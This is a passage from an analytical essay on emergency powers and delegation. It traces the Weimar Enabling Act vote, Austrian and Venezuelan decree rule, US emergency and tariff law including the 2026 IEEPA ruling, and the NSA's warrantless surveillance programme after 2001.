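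At the Reichsrat meeting on 16 February, only Bavaria and Baden protested against letting a commissioner cast a state's votes. The other states were in much the same position as the spared group in Weingast's coordination problem, since they had so far lost nothing from the takeover. In March, Hitler's government appointed commissioners in nine more states, including Bavaria and Baden.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

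Hitler's cabinet discussed an enabling act on its first day in office. According to the minutes in Morsey, Alfred Hugenberg, who led the Nazis' conservative partner, the German National People's Party, proposed suppressing the Communists to get a two-thirds majority. Hitler feared a general strike and preferred new elections. The next day Papen, now vice-chancellor, said it would be best to decide that the coming election would be the last, and Hitler promised that it would be.

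Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February. On the night of 27 February the Reichstag building burned. The government immediately blamed the Communists, though historians still argue about who was behind the fire. On 28 February Hindenburg signed a decree "for the protection of people and state", which suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 "until further notice". The decree also let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order, and introduced the death penalty for several crimes, including arson. The Reichstag could have annulled the decree under the third paragraph of Article 48, but no Reichstag was sitting.

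Police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats within days, and the authorities banned opposition newspapers and meetings. In the election on 5 March the Nazis still won only 43.9 percent of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats. Hugenberg's party added 52, giving the coalition a majority of 340, well short of two thirds. The Communists won 81 seats, but Hitler told the cabinet two days later that their deputies would not appear because they were in custody. His interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, joked in a speech that more useful work in concentration camps would keep them from attending.

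### The vote on the Enabling Act

An act that let the cabinet depart from the constitution amounted to a constitutional amendment. Under Article 76, an amendment required two thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote for it. The Reichstag had 647 members, so at least 432 had to attend.

This gave the opposition a chance to block the act by staying away. Without the 81 Communists and 120 Social Democrats, 446 deputies were left, 14 more than a valid vote required. If the 19 deputies of the Catholic Bavarian People's Party had also stayed away, no valid vote could have taken place.

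Frick responded by changing the Reichstag's rules of procedure. Under the new rule, deputies who stayed away without leave counted as present, and the Reichstag's president, the Nazi Hermann Göring, decided whose absence was excused. The Social Democrats objected that the purpose was to prevent a boycott. The Catholic Centre Party voted for the change, arguing that neither the Reichstag nor its committee was the place to decide whether the rule amended the constitution. Schneider considers the rule a plain breach of Article 76 and thinks the Reichstag gave up parliamentary democracy by adopting it, before it reached the Enabling Act.

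The government also wanted the votes of the Centre, which had 73 seats. Göring had suggested telling the party that all its civil servants would lose their posts if it refused. Hitler assured its chairman, Ludwig Kaas, that the president could still dismiss him as chancellor at any time. Brüning, by then a Centre deputy, later recalled that Hitler and Frick had also promised a letter about undoing the Fire Decree's restrictions on civil liberties, but the letter never came.

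Letters in Morsey show that some deputies understood the consequences of their vote. Eugen Bolz of the Centre wrote to his wife that whatever the party did would be disastrous, and that its predicament would probably force it to agree. A Bavarian deputy named Wiedemann told his wife that the vote meant the Reichstag was signing its own death sentence.

On 23 March the Reichstag met in an opera house, with Nazi stormtroopers in and around the hall. Otto Wels spoke against the act for the Social Democrats, and all 94 Social Democrats present voted no. The other 444 deputies present voted yes. Of the 109 who were missing, 81 were Communists and 26 were Social Democrats whom the police had arrested or who had fled. The other two came from the Centre and the German People's Party.

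With 538 deputies present, the act needed 359 votes. Göring announced that it needed 252. He had left the Communists out of the membership, which reduced it to 566, and then taken two thirds of two thirds of that number. Both steps were wrong, but the act also had enough votes by the correct method.

The table shows what other attendance and other votes would have produced, on the assumption that all the missing deputies would have voted no.

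| Case | Present | Votes for | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote as it happened | 538 | 444 | 359 | Passes by 85 |
| Every deputy present | 647 | 444 | 432 | Passes by 12 |
| Centre votes no | 538 | 372 | 359 | Passes by 13 |
| Every deputy present and Centre votes no | 647 | 372 | 432 | Fails by 60 |
| Centre and Bavarian People's Party vote no | 538 | 353 | 359 | Fails by 6 |

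So neither the arrests nor the Centre decided the outcome alone, but the arrests changed how many parties had to resist. In a full chamber, either Catholic party could have stopped the act by itself, since even without the 19 Bavarians the act would have had only 425 votes, too few to pass. With 109 deputies missing, both parties had to vote no to stop it, and a party that did so alone would have been punished without changing the result. This resembles the two-group example in which neither group can stop the ruler without the other.

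The margin of six in the last row doesn't mean the act had a real chance of defeat. Göring had already told the cabinet that he could get the majority by sending some Social Democrats out of the hall. Removing nine would have been enough, because with 529 deputies present the act would have needed only 353 votes.

The Reichsrat let the act pass that evening, unanimously and without debate. Its delegates voted on their governments' instructions, and by then the Nazis controlled every state government, nine of them through commissioners they had installed under the Fire Decree. Papen's delegates cast the Prussian government's votes, although the court had left those votes to Braun.

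### The safeguards in the act

The Enabling Act contained five limits, and Hitler told the Reichstag that he would need the act in only a limited number of cases. The cabinet made 218 laws in the rest of 1933. The Reichstag passed seven more before the regime fell, two of which extended the act. Schneider traces what happened to each limit.

- *The Reichstag as an institution.* Cabinet laws could not affect it. The government voided the Communists' seats on 31 March and the Social Democrats' in July, and on 14 July it banned every party except the Nazis. The Reichstag continued to exist, with only Hitler's followers in it.
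- *The Reichsrat as an institution.* The act protected it in the same way. The government first brought the states under its control, which left the chamber with no will of its own, and then abolished it in February 1934.
- *The rights of the president.* These were to remain untouched, but the act itself let the chancellor sign and publish the cabinet's laws, so the president could no longer hold one up. A law of 1 August 1934 merged the presidency with the chancellorship, and Hindenburg died the next day.
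- *A change of government.* The act was to lapse if another government replaced the present one. Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, and the general view among lawyers was that the government remained the same as long as Hitler led it.
- *The expiry date.* The act was to end on 1 April 1937. The Reichstag extended it in January 1937 and again in January 1939, this time until 10 May 1943. On that day Hitler extended it by his own decree, reserving the right to have the Reichstag confirm this later.

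A sunset clause works only if the people who decide on renewal might refuse, and by 1937 Hitler had chosen all of them. Strikingly, he still sought extensions of the act. Schneider also criticises legal writers of the time, who dismissed the act's limits by arguing that the new order had given it a new meaning.

### The clause or the people who used it

Article 48, which many accounts blame for the collapse of the Weimar Republic, was badly drafted. It set no time limit on emergency decrees, so the Reichstag Fire Decree stayed in force for twelve years. The constitution also let the president judge whether there was an emergency, issue the decrees, choose the chancellor who countersigned them and dissolve the parliament that could repeal them. These powers made Hindenburg much like Carl Schmitt's sovereign, who decides on the exception.

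Ebert had the same emergency clause and power of dissolution as Hindenburg, issued more decrees, and left a working republic. By 1933 the text was the same, but the president and the parties had changed. The majority that annulled the decrees in July 1930 combined Social Democrats with Nazis, Communists and Hugenberg's party, who could never have governed together. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so no democratic coalition could have had a majority, however the emergency clause had been written.

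Hindenburg gave up his powers with little resistance. In cabinet on 15 March 1933, Hugenberg asked whether the president would take part in making laws under the Enabling Act. Otto Meissner, the president's own state secretary, replied that this was unnecessary and that Hindenburg would not ask for it. A letter in Morsey shows that the justice minister was dismayed, because he thought the president's involvement was essential.

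Better drafting might not have stopped the Reichstag Fire Decree. If Article 48 had ended every decree after 30 days unless the Reichstag approved it, the coalition's 340 seats would have been enough to approve this one. A two-thirds requirement would have been harder to meet, but Hitler could have looked for another legal basis, as Austria's chancellor did in March 1933 with an old wartime statute.

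The constitution's text is easier to blame for what the decrees made possible. They gave police and officials legal grounds to arrest deputies and take over state governments. Arnold Brecht, who had represented Braun's government in the Reichsrat, believed that judges and officials would probably have fought an open coup but felt they had to obey a lawfully appointed chancellor backed by an act of parliament. Schneider agrees. Brecht was one of these officials and had reason to think well of them, so his claim deserves some caution. If he was right, legal form can help people coordinate to obey as well as to resist.

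On balance, the weak clause sped up the takeover and gave it legal cover, but it mattered as much as it did because the president and most of the parties were unwilling or too frightened to use the powers they still had.

### What the Basic Law changed

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 addressed both explanations. It removed the president's power to issue emergency decrees and most of his say over who governs. The Bundestag, the new parliament, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so a majority united only by opposition to the government cannot bring it down. A statute that delegates rule-making to the executive must state the content, purpose and extent of the power.

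Constitutional amendments now need the votes of two thirds of all members of the Bundestag, including those absent, and two thirds of the votes in the chamber of the states. Under such a rule, the Enabling Act would have needed 432 votes in the Reichstag in 1933, despite the arrests. Either Catholic party could then have blocked it alone, at least until the government voided the Communists' seats a week later.

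Article 79 also forbids amending some principles, including democracy, human dignity and the division of the country into states that share in legislation. Schmitt had argued in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution did not include the power to destroy its basic structure. Thoma and Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator on the Weimar constitution, rejected this because Article 76 contained no such limit. Their view prevailed at the time, which is partly why Schneider considers the content of the Enabling Act legal by the standards of 1933. He has no doubt, however, that keeping the Communist deputies out was unconstitutional.

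The Basic Law had no full set of emergency powers until 1968. The rules added that year divided the powers that Article 48 had combined. The Bundestag must normally find that the country is under armed attack or faces an imminent one, by two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of its members. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, must agree. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during this state of defence, and the Bundestag can end it at any time with the Bundesrat's consent. No German government has yet asked for a state of defence.

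## Powers that legislatures delegate and cannot easily take back

In July 1917 Austria's imperial parliament passed an enabling act that let the government take whatever measures it needed to keep the wartime economy running and supply the population. The empire collapsed the next year, but the act stayed in force in the new republic, according to Austria-Forum's *Kriegswirtschaftliches Ermächtigungsgesetz*. Cabinets used it with parliament's approval and submitted their decrees to it for confirmation. From 1928 they quietly stopped submitting them, according to the House of Austrian History's *economy enabling act*.

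On 4 March 1933, all three presiding officers of the National Council, the main chamber of Austria's parliament, resigned while trying to tip a very close vote. The law had no provision for a session without a presiding officer. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss announced that parliament had eliminated itself, and police stopped the deputies who tried to meet again. He then governed by decree under the 1917 act until he imposed an authoritarian constitution in May 1934. He used the decrees against political opponents and issued one that kept the constitutional court from sitting.

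Austria's constitution already had a clause for when parliament could not meet. According to Austria-Forum's *Notverordnung*, Article 18 let the president issue urgent decrees on the cabinet's proposal, but a parliamentary subcommittee had to be involved, and the decrees could not change the constitution. Dollfuss preferred the old act because it had weaker conditions. When two laws grant similar powers, a leader can choose the less strict one, so the stricter law restrains him very little.

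For more than fourteen years a simple majority could have repealed the 1917 act, but few deputies had a pressing reason to do so. After March 1933 no parliament was sitting to repeal it, and it remained law until July 1946.

Venezuela's legislature repeatedly gave President Hugo Chávez the power to make laws by decree, which the 1999 constitution allows if three fifths of the National Assembly approve. He received this power for a year in 2000 and made little use of it until shortly before it expired, when he issued 49 decrees. He received it again for 18 months in 2007. In December 2010, an outgoing assembly gave him another 18 months, a few weeks before a new assembly with a much larger opposition took its seats. The decrees stayed in force after the grants expired, and the last grant let the outgoing majority limit what the new assembly could control.

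### The arithmetic of a veto

The US president can veto a law that would take a power away from him. Congress can therefore give him a power by simple majority, but needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to take it back against his will.

In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that the United States had been under a declared emergency since 1933. Four declarations were still in force, and about 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act requires a president to declare an emergency publicly and name the statutes he will use, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress also kept a *legislative veto*, the power to end an emergency by majority vote in both chambers without the president's signature.

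This check lasted less than ten years. Jagdish Chadha, a student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives overruled the judge under a statute that let either chamber do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court decided that Congress could change someone's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president for signature or veto.

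In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which Justice Byron White noted in dissent appeared in nearly 200 statutes. The ruling enforced a written limit on how Congress makes law, but it also removed one of the main limits on the president's emergency powers while leaving those powers in place. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that Congress now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto it.

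If all members vote, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a bill that grants a power, though Senate rules often require 60 votes to end debate first. Before *Chadha*, the same majorities could also end an emergency. The president can now veto that decision, and overriding the veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so the president can keep an emergency in force with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators.

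President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 15 February 2019 to get money for a wall on the Mexican border (Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, 2019). Congress had just approved much less than he wanted. Both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so the number of votes needed varied with attendance.

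| Vote in 2019 | To end the emergency | To keep it | Two thirds of those voting | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 26 February | 245 | 182 | 285 | 40 |
| Senate, 14 March | 59 | 41 | 67 | 8 |
| House, attempt to override, 26 March | 248 | 181 | 286 | 38 |
| Senate, 25 September | 54 | 41 | 64 | 10 |
| House, 27 September | 236 | 174 | 274 | 38 |
| Senate, attempt to override, 17 October | 53 | 36 | 60 | 7 |

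Under the 1976 rules, the emergency would have ended on 14 March. Instead it lasted until January 2021, when Joe Biden became president and ended it. The comparison is imperfect because some Republicans may have felt free to vote against Trump only because they knew he would win anyway.

Madison hoped that members of Congress would defend their own branch. The border emergency concerned spending, probably Congress's most important power. Twelve Republican senators voted to end it, but the other 41 Republicans supported the president. This fits Levinson's doubt that a senator's career depends on guarding the Senate's powers.

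Even a simple majority is sometimes unwilling to use the procedure. In March 2025 the House's Republican majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days under the National Emergencies Act. The rule suspended the deadline that would have forced a vote on the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

Congress has occasionally overridden a veto to limit presidential power. In 1973 it passed the War Powers Resolution, which restricts military action without its consent, over Richard Nixon's veto, with four votes to spare in the House. The Watergate scandal had badly weakened Nixon, and his successor, Gerald Ford, signed the National Emergencies Act without resistance. Such conditions are rare, and emergencies accumulate in the meantime. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a ruling on tariffs, Chief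 Justice John Roberts writes that dozens of emergencies are still in force under a single statute. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

### Tariffs under an emergency statute

That statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in October 1917, a few months after Austria passed its own wartime act. Like the Austrian act, the American one stayed in force after the war. A House committee complained in 1977 that successive presidents had turned one section of it into something quite different from what Congress had intended in 1917.

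Congress meant IEEPA to be narrower. The president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Presidents have mostly used it for sanctions, such as a ban on diamonds from insurgents in Sierra Leone, and for almost fifty years none used it for tariffs.

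In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. Within a week he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125. His lawyers argued that courts could not review his declaration of an emergency. Roberts observed that, on this view, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president.

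Small businesses and twelve states sued over the tariffs, and on 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise them. The government had relied on the president's power under the act to "regulate" importation. The majority replied that a tariff is a tax, that the constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that no other statute used the word "regulate" to include taxation. When Congress had let presidents impose duties, it had always said so explicitly, and had usually added caps, time limits or investigations.

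The six justices disagreed about part of the reasoning. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which officials who claim an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Gorsuch defended the doctrine by arguing that if judges read a doubtful statute in the president's favour, the power may prove "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", because any president has a reason to veto a bill taking it back. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

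This is a good reason for courts to read such statutes narrowly. If a court does so, a president who wants more power has to find the votes in Congress for a clearer law, whereas Congress would need two thirds of both houses to reverse a broad reading over the president's veto.

But the ruling left the emergency declarations and the measures other than tariffs in effect, as Mondaq's *Understanding The New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) notes. The majority did not address the challengers' further argument that long-standing trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary" threat.

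### Replacing one statute with another

In his dissent, Brett Kavanaugh predicted that the decision might not stop presidents from imposing most of the same tariffs. He listed five other statutes they could use, which set quite different conditions.

| Legal basis | What must happen first | Limits on the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, as the government read it | The president declares an emergency | None |
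| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | The president finds a serious balance-of-payments problem | 15 percent, for 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 201, Trade Act of 1974 | A trade commission investigates, holds hearings and finds serious injury to an industry | 50 percent, falling after a year |
| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | The trade representative investigates, consults and publishes findings of unfair practices | No fixed cap |
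| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | The commerce secretary finds a threat to national security from imports of a product | No fixed cap, but only for the products investigated |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | The president finds that a country burdens American commerce | 50 percent |

Trump obeyed the ruling but began working around it the same day. He ordered agencies to stop collecting the IEEPA tariffs and invoked Section 122 to impose a 10 percent tariff on most imports, which took effect on 24 February, according to Mondaq's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Presidents had hardly used Section 122 in fifty years. Trump announced on social media that he would raise the rate to 15 percent, but the rate in the legal order stayed at 10 percent, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump's temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*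 (2026).

Congress did not extend the tariff, so it expired on 24 July. That day the administration imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent under Section 301 on 60 economies, which supply more than 99 percent of American imports. Its stated reason, according to Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026), was that these economies had failed to ban goods made with forced labour. In November the trade representative proposed a further round against 14 economies for building too much factory capacity.

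The administration's reasons for the tariffs changed from drugs and trade deficits to the balance of payments, then to forced labour and excess capacity, while the policy stayed much the same. This suggests that it chose the tariffs first and then looked for a statute that would allow them. The conditions in the statutes still had some effect on how fast it could act and how high it could set tariffs.

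The ruling lowered tariffs modestly. The average rate was about 12 percent in November, down from more than 14 percent before the ruling, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*. Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a research group, expected the new round of tariffs to bring the rate back to roughly its old level. Monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. The government also had to refund importers who had paid the unlawful tariffs.

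The difference in speed was larger. Under IEEPA, Trump had changed the tariff rate on Chinese goods overnight. The trade representative opened the investigations into excess capacity on 11 March and published findings on 25 November, more than eight months later. Officials heard nearly 140 witnesses and received over 1,070 written comments, according to Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026). The tariffs were still only proposals with no starting date, and National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) puts the first hearings on them in late January 2027.

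Losing one delegated power mattered, but less than the size of the legal defeat suggests. Trump could still tax nearly all imports, but he lost most of his ability to threaten a country with a new tariff that would take effect by the next morning. Affected businesses gained time and a public hearing. The effect of losing a delegated power depends on what the next best statute allows, and Congress had left several good alternatives available.

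Governments can substitute one legal power for another in other fields too. Israel's government moved its phone tracking from emergency regulations to a clause in the ISA Law within two weeks. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, still lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. A legislature that repeals one broad power without checking which others overlap with it may change little except which law the government cites.

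### Youngstown and the habit of deference

In April 1952, during the Korean War, US President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 but instead let them seek a court order to delay a strike for 80 days. Truman did not use that procedure. The Supreme Court decided against him by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the most famous American ruling against a president's emergency action. He returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

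Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become more influential than the majority's. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised his action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when he acted against its will. Jackson had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, and he discussed how German governments had used Article 48. He warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", a line Roberts quoted in the tariff case. But he also wrote that courts could not preserve Congress's power if Congress let it slip away.

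Courts have often deferred to presidents in other cases. The opinions in *Learning Resources* argue over three of them.

- *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) upheld a statute that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. The opinion said that Congress could delegate more freely in foreign affairs.
- *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) let President Ronald Reagan suspend American lawsuits against Iran as part of the agreement that freed the hostages. The justices conceded that IEEPA did not authorise this, but relied partly on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements.
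- In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the lead opinion found that a law authorising "necessary and appropriate force" after the attacks of September 2001 allowed the military to detain an American citizen, although it did not mention detention. Hamdi did win the right to contest the grounds for holding him.

*Dames & Moore* makes the veto a greater obstacle for Congress. If judges treat Congress's silence as consent, a majority that objects but falls short of two thirds loses the vote and also risks strengthening the president's legal position. Other members may stay silent because they expect to lose, and a later court may count that silence in the president's favour.

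Gorsuch reconciled these cases with the tariff ruling by pointing to the president's own constitutional powers. Presidents command the army and negotiate with foreign governments, so in *Hamdi* and *Dames & Moore* the president did not rely only on power from Congress. The power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs entirely to Congress, as Trump's lawyers admitted. Truman claimed powers as commander-in-chief, but the court did not accept that they let him seize steel mills at home.

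Posner and Vermeule's theory suggests a political explanation instead. Truman was deeply unpopular in 1952, and Trump's tariffs coincided with voters' anger over the cost of living, whereas Reagan was carrying out a deal that had brought hostages home. There are too few cases to rule out either explanation. The justices' earlier votes are some evidence that law did not decide everything. In 2023 the court stopped Biden from using an emergency statute to cancel $430 billion of student debt. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against both Biden and Trump. The three liberal justices sided with Biden and against Trump, and the other three did the reverse. The statutes differed, so each justice may have had good reasons, but a president facing this court could expect the outcome to depend on Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett.

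The tariff ruling may also be a weak precedent. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, because three in the majority did not rely on it and the three dissenters would exempt foreign affairs cases. A future president relying on a broadly worded statute on another foreign matter could still win in court.

### Whether legislatures can do without delegation

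Kagan defended delegation in an earlier dissent, which Gorsuch quotes to answer it. She argued that members of Congress often know too little to regulate a technical subject well and cannot foresee how conditions will change. She also credited delegation to agencies with helping to build the modern country. Most delegated powers never come close to causing a constitutional crisis. Officials use them to set safety standards, freeze the assets of terrorist groups or adjust a tariff when foreign costs change, and Congress could not do all this by passing a new statute each time.

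Kavanaugh added that a strict rule against delegation could invalidate embargoes, asset freezes and many older tariff laws. Such a rule would be hard to defend, given what these powers do in an ordinary year.

Legislatures neglect delegated powers partly because these powers are usually harmless. Austria's 1917 act was useful for years, and IEEPA was used mostly without controversy for almost half a century before 2025. A legislature judges a power by the officials who hold it at the time, but the power may later pass to someone very different. The practical choice is therefore which limits to write into the grant. A statute can require an investigation by someone other than the president, cap what he may do, or state which facts must exist before he acts, and still leave technical detail to agencies.

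The terms can also change who needs a majority in Congress. Some reformers want every declared emergency to expire automatically unless Congress approves it. A president would then need majorities in both chambers to continue an emergency, and either chamber could end it by doing nothing. Section 122 tariffs already expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, and a worldwide tariff ended this way in July 2026 without a vote in Congress. But the administration had Section 301 tariffs, which had no 150-day limit, ready to start the same day.

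## Secret reinterpretation of surveillance law after 2001

In October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States government, began surveillance that a 1978 statute appeared to forbid. Congress had not repealed the statute, but a Justice Department lawyer argued in a classified memo that it did not bind the president. Importers can read both laws when a president swaps one tariff statute for another, but this reinterpretation was secret, and the public learned of the programme only four years later. It is probably the closest precedent for a written limit on a powerful technology that remains law while its meaning changes, and much of what armed forces do with AI is also secret.

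### What the 1978 Act required

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after a Senate committee found that intelligence agencies had spied for decades on Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr. The government generally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to tap communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and is using the line or account the government wants to tap (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

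Congress also made FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of carrying out such surveillance, and officials who went outside them risked five years in prison. Under the act's emergency provisions, the attorney general could start a wiretap at once and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could authorize surveillance without court orders for 15 days, to give Congress time to amend the act if the war required it.

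FISA avoided most of the faults of Weimar's Article 48. It set short deadlines and specified what officials had to prove, to whom they had to prove it, and whether war would suspend the law.

### One lawyer's memo

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without court orders when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism. The NSA also began collecting records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The programme's official name was the President's Surveillance Program, and its code name was Stellarwind.

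Attorney General John Ashcroft certified that the programme was legal on the day he first heard of it. Four weeks later, John Yoo wrote the memo justifying it for the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to search without a warrant for national security, and that FISA should therefore count as one lawful way among others to authorise surveillance. He did not discuss FISA's 15-day wartime clause, which suggests that Congress had meant to bind presidents in wartime, or *Youngstown*, the obvious precedent against his argument.

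Another lawyer might have noticed these gaps, but nobody else in Yoo's office, including his superior, had clearance to know about the programme. The White House also refused to show the memo to the NSA's general counsel. The *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, a 2009 review that Congress ordered from the inspectors general of five agencies, criticised this reliance on a single lawyer.

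Each authorisation lasted about 45 days. According to the Inspectors General, the CIA assessed the terrorist threat before each renewal until the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence took over the task in 2005. Bush signed more than 40 authorisations in a little over five years. The time limit worked like a sunset clause in which the people who used the power also decided whether they still needed it.

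The NSA needed the phone companies' help to run the programme because the calls passed through their equipment. It told the companies in letters that the president had authorised the collection and that the attorney general had found it lawful. Most of the companies it approached cooperated. Qwest refused because the government had no warrant, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Anthropic later took a similar position when it refused to permit domestic surveillance with its AI models.

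### The government's defence

Officials feared a second attack, and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, argued that FISA was too slow to follow suspects who kept changing phones. The government considered the 72-hour rule less helpful than it seemed because the attorney general had to be satisfied beforehand that the full application would succeed.

The legal defence improved after Yoo left. From 2004 the Justice Department relied mainly on the September 2001 law authorising military force. The lead opinion in *Hamdi* had applied that law to detention, so it was not absurd to argue that it also allowed the NSA to listen to the enemy's calls. The government could also quote the specialist appeals court for FISA cases. In a 2002 remark that did not decide the case before it, that court took for granted that presidents had some inherent power to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance without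 a warrant.

I find neither point enough.

The 2001 law authorising military force does not mention surveillance, whereas FISA expressly covered wartime surveillance. The administration could have asked for permission for the programme when Congress amended FISA in the Patriot Act in October 2001, but it did not. Alberto Gonzales, by then attorney general, said in December 2005 that members of Congress had advised that such an amendment would be difficult or impossible to get.

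The evidence that the programme was necessary was also weak. The review found its effectiveness unclear, according to a *New York Times* account quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi, 2009). The reviewers interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo and two other senior figures declined to speak to them (Democracy Now!, *Gov’t Report*, 2009).

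### The threat to resign

In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, reviewed Yoo's work and concluded that it could not support parts of the programme. The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March 2004. Ashcroft was in hospital, so his deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general and refused to certify the renewal. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales, then White House counsel, and Bush's chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask him to sign, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's.

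Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and gave way. Within about two weeks the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, the part of the program that Goldsmith found hardest to defend.

These officials were Bush's own appointees and wanted to catch terrorists as much as he did, so their refusal is good evidence that law can matter to people who share a leader's aims. They also had political leverage, since mass resignations eight months before an election would have badly hurt Bush politically. But they objected to the legal basis more than to the surveillance. In July 2004 the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of internet records under another part of FISA, and the collection resumed after a break of less than four months.

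Bush's order of 11 March also redefined "acquired" so that the NSA acquired a record only when someone searched for it and retrieved it. Copying millions of records into a database therefore did not count. The Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) contains a much fuller account of the dispute than the public review, but it stayed classified until a lawsuit by *The New York Times* forced the DOJ to release parts of it in 2015 and 2016.

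### How the law moved toward the practice

*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretaps on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush confirmed them the next day but said nothing about the bulk records. A federal judge ruled the wiretaps illegal in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

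The disclosure pushed the government to seek a firmer legal basis. In January 2007 a judge of the surveillance court approved the wiretaps on a new reading of FISA, and Bush let his authorisation lapse. Another judge rejected that reading in the spring. In August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a six-month law that allowed surveillance of people believed to be abroad without individual court orders.

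The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 made the change last. Section 702 lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence draw up general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad. The court reviews the procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the act as codifying parts of Stellarwind. The act also tightened the exclusivity clause, so that only a statute that expressly authorises surveillance can provide another legal basis for it. This ruled out the argument that the 2001 law on military force implicitly authorised surveillance.

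The 2008 act required courts to dismiss the dozens of pending lawsuits against the phone companies if the attorney general certified that a company had acted on a written request that described the surveillance as authorised and lawful. A judge dismissed the suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. Its defenders argued that companies had relied in good faith on assurances they could not check. That argument is fair to the companies, but immunity also gives the next company reason to think that cooperating is safe, and it leaves a refusal like Qwest's unrewarded.

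### The secret meaning of Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". In May 2006 the court used Section 215 to order phone companies to hand over their customers' call records in bulk every day. The government argued that all the records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them and it could find those calls only by searching the whole collection.

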